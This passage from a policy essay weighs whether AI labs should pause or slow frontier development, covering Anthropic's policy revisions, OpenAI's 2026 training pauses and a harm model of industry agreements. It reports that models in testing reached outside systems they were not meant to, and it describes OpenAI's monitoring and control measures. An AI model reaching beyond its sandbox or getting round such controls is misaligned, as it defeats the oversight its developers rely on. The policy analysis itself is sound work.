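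The three later revisions that Anthropic (2026) lists by the end of May did not restore the commitment to pause. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause in circumstances the policy doesn't cover. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

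GovAI's main criticism is that without the commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and a risk report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but defends deployment won't get the same reaction. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the deployment of its most capable models. It also argues that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

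Even so, GovAI ended up more positive than it began, because it prefers an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic won't keep. That preference is fair, but Anthropic could have been honest and still kept a default in favour of delay, by requiring published evidence about competitors before each exception.

The company has since shown that it can delay without a binding promise. Eadicicco reported that it planned to use its six-week delay in November to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. Amodei said no security or safety risk had prompted the delay. In the displacement model, a short delay spent on safeguards is the kind of pause most likely to reduce harm.

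### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after models in testing or training had reached outside systems they were not supposed to. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and stopped many other research tasks until it could move them to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment research first. While its largest run was on hold, it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and to check its safeguards, so it combined a pause with a slowdown.

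Before work resumed, OpenAI wanted stronger barriers around any program that ran code written by a model, and enough separation from the internet that a single break-in would not give a model internet access. It also wanted to monitor more of its training and have better evidence that the models behaved as intended. It did not publish a numerical standard for any of this.

In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported that training resumed on October 1, with the models disconnected from the internet.

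OpenAI's rules for individual tasks are closer to the least-harm presumption than its decisions about whole models, because the rules favour stopping when the evidence is inconclusive. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the task. The software that runs OpenAI's models must also get permission from a central system, the Control Room, before a model can respond. If the Control Room fails, it blocks all requests until it is working again.

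Such rules work because stopping one task for an hour has little downside and gives rivals no reason to do more, so d is close to zero. Stopping a whole generation of models could have a much larger downside and last long enough for rivals to respond. OpenAI's success with quick interruptions is therefore weak evidence that the same default would reduce harm when the stop lasts a year.

The Preparedness Framework already applied to some training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, because the company could not rule out the "Critical" level. In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and it intended to involve outside organisations.

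Until OpenAI publishes the revised text, outsiders can't say whether it will include a test for choosing between slowing down and pausing. OpenAI's announcements so far describe the conditions it needs to meet to continue. A developer could meet all of them and still do less harm by waiting than by continuing.

### The case for slowing down together

If the main argument against pausing is that rivals will carry on, an agreement might remove it. Axios reports that frontier AI companies joined in signing a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. In the letter, as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories ask governments to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They do not promise to slow down. AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers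 in a country, or worldwide, may build AI above a given level of ability. It suggests that starting with American regulation may be better than waiting for an international agreement.

Amodei went further in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As he later summarised it, he wanted companies to admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and democratic governments to work with industry to govern the pace of AI. He also wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He still considers a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

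In November he outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also preparing a policy framework on the pace of development.

OpenAI's proposed shared standards would instead let companies keep developing more capable models, as long as they had adequate safeguards at each agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom, OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores, and that the scores don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning.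 A model could therefore become much more capable in other ways without reaching a limit based mainly on perplexity.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Meta's decision shows that a company can delay a launch without an industry agreement. It is weaker evidence that a company would slow training without one, since a company that delays a launch may still run the model internally and train its successor.

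President Trump vowed the same month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*. Supporters of that position could argue that limiting only American companies would leave d high, because Chinese developers would carry on. But the administration has not rejected every joint measure. Amodei says the White House's voluntary accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and welcomed its new channel for reporting AI incidents to China.

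### Does agreement change the least harmful option?

An agreement can turn a pause that would raise harm into one that reduces it, by lowering d or m. Suppose d is 0.8 and m is 1.5. Their product is 1.2, so a developer that pauses alone raises harm by 20%. If an agreement to slow down covers enough rivals to halve d, the product falls to 0.6 and pausing reduces harm by 40%. If the agreement instead sets common safeguards that lower m to 1, the product is 0.8 and pausing reduces harm by 20%. Amodei's proposals for pacing mainly affect d, while OpenAI's standards mainly affect m.

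An agreement's effect depends heavily on which developers stay out. If the least careful ones refuse to sign, any work that still moves away from the signatories will go to them. With d at 0.4 and m at 2.5, the product is 1, and pausing achieves nothing. An agreement among the most careful companies could do less good than one would expect from its membership, and persuading one reckless developer to join could be worth more than persuading several careful ones.

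Even a good agreement does not settle whether to pause. Once all developers have similar safeguards, the presumption treats a pause as the less harmful option, but a developer may still continue if the benefits exceed k times the harm. Opponents of a slowdown can argue this by citing medical research or economic growth, but they would also have to show that stronger monitoring or a short delay could not preserve most of the benefit.

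An agreement also needs inspection. If a developer pauses because it believes an agreement has cut d to 0.4, but its rivals are secretly training as much as before, the product is still 1.2 and the pause raises harm. Outside evaluators could detect some of this cheating, but only in companies that let them in.
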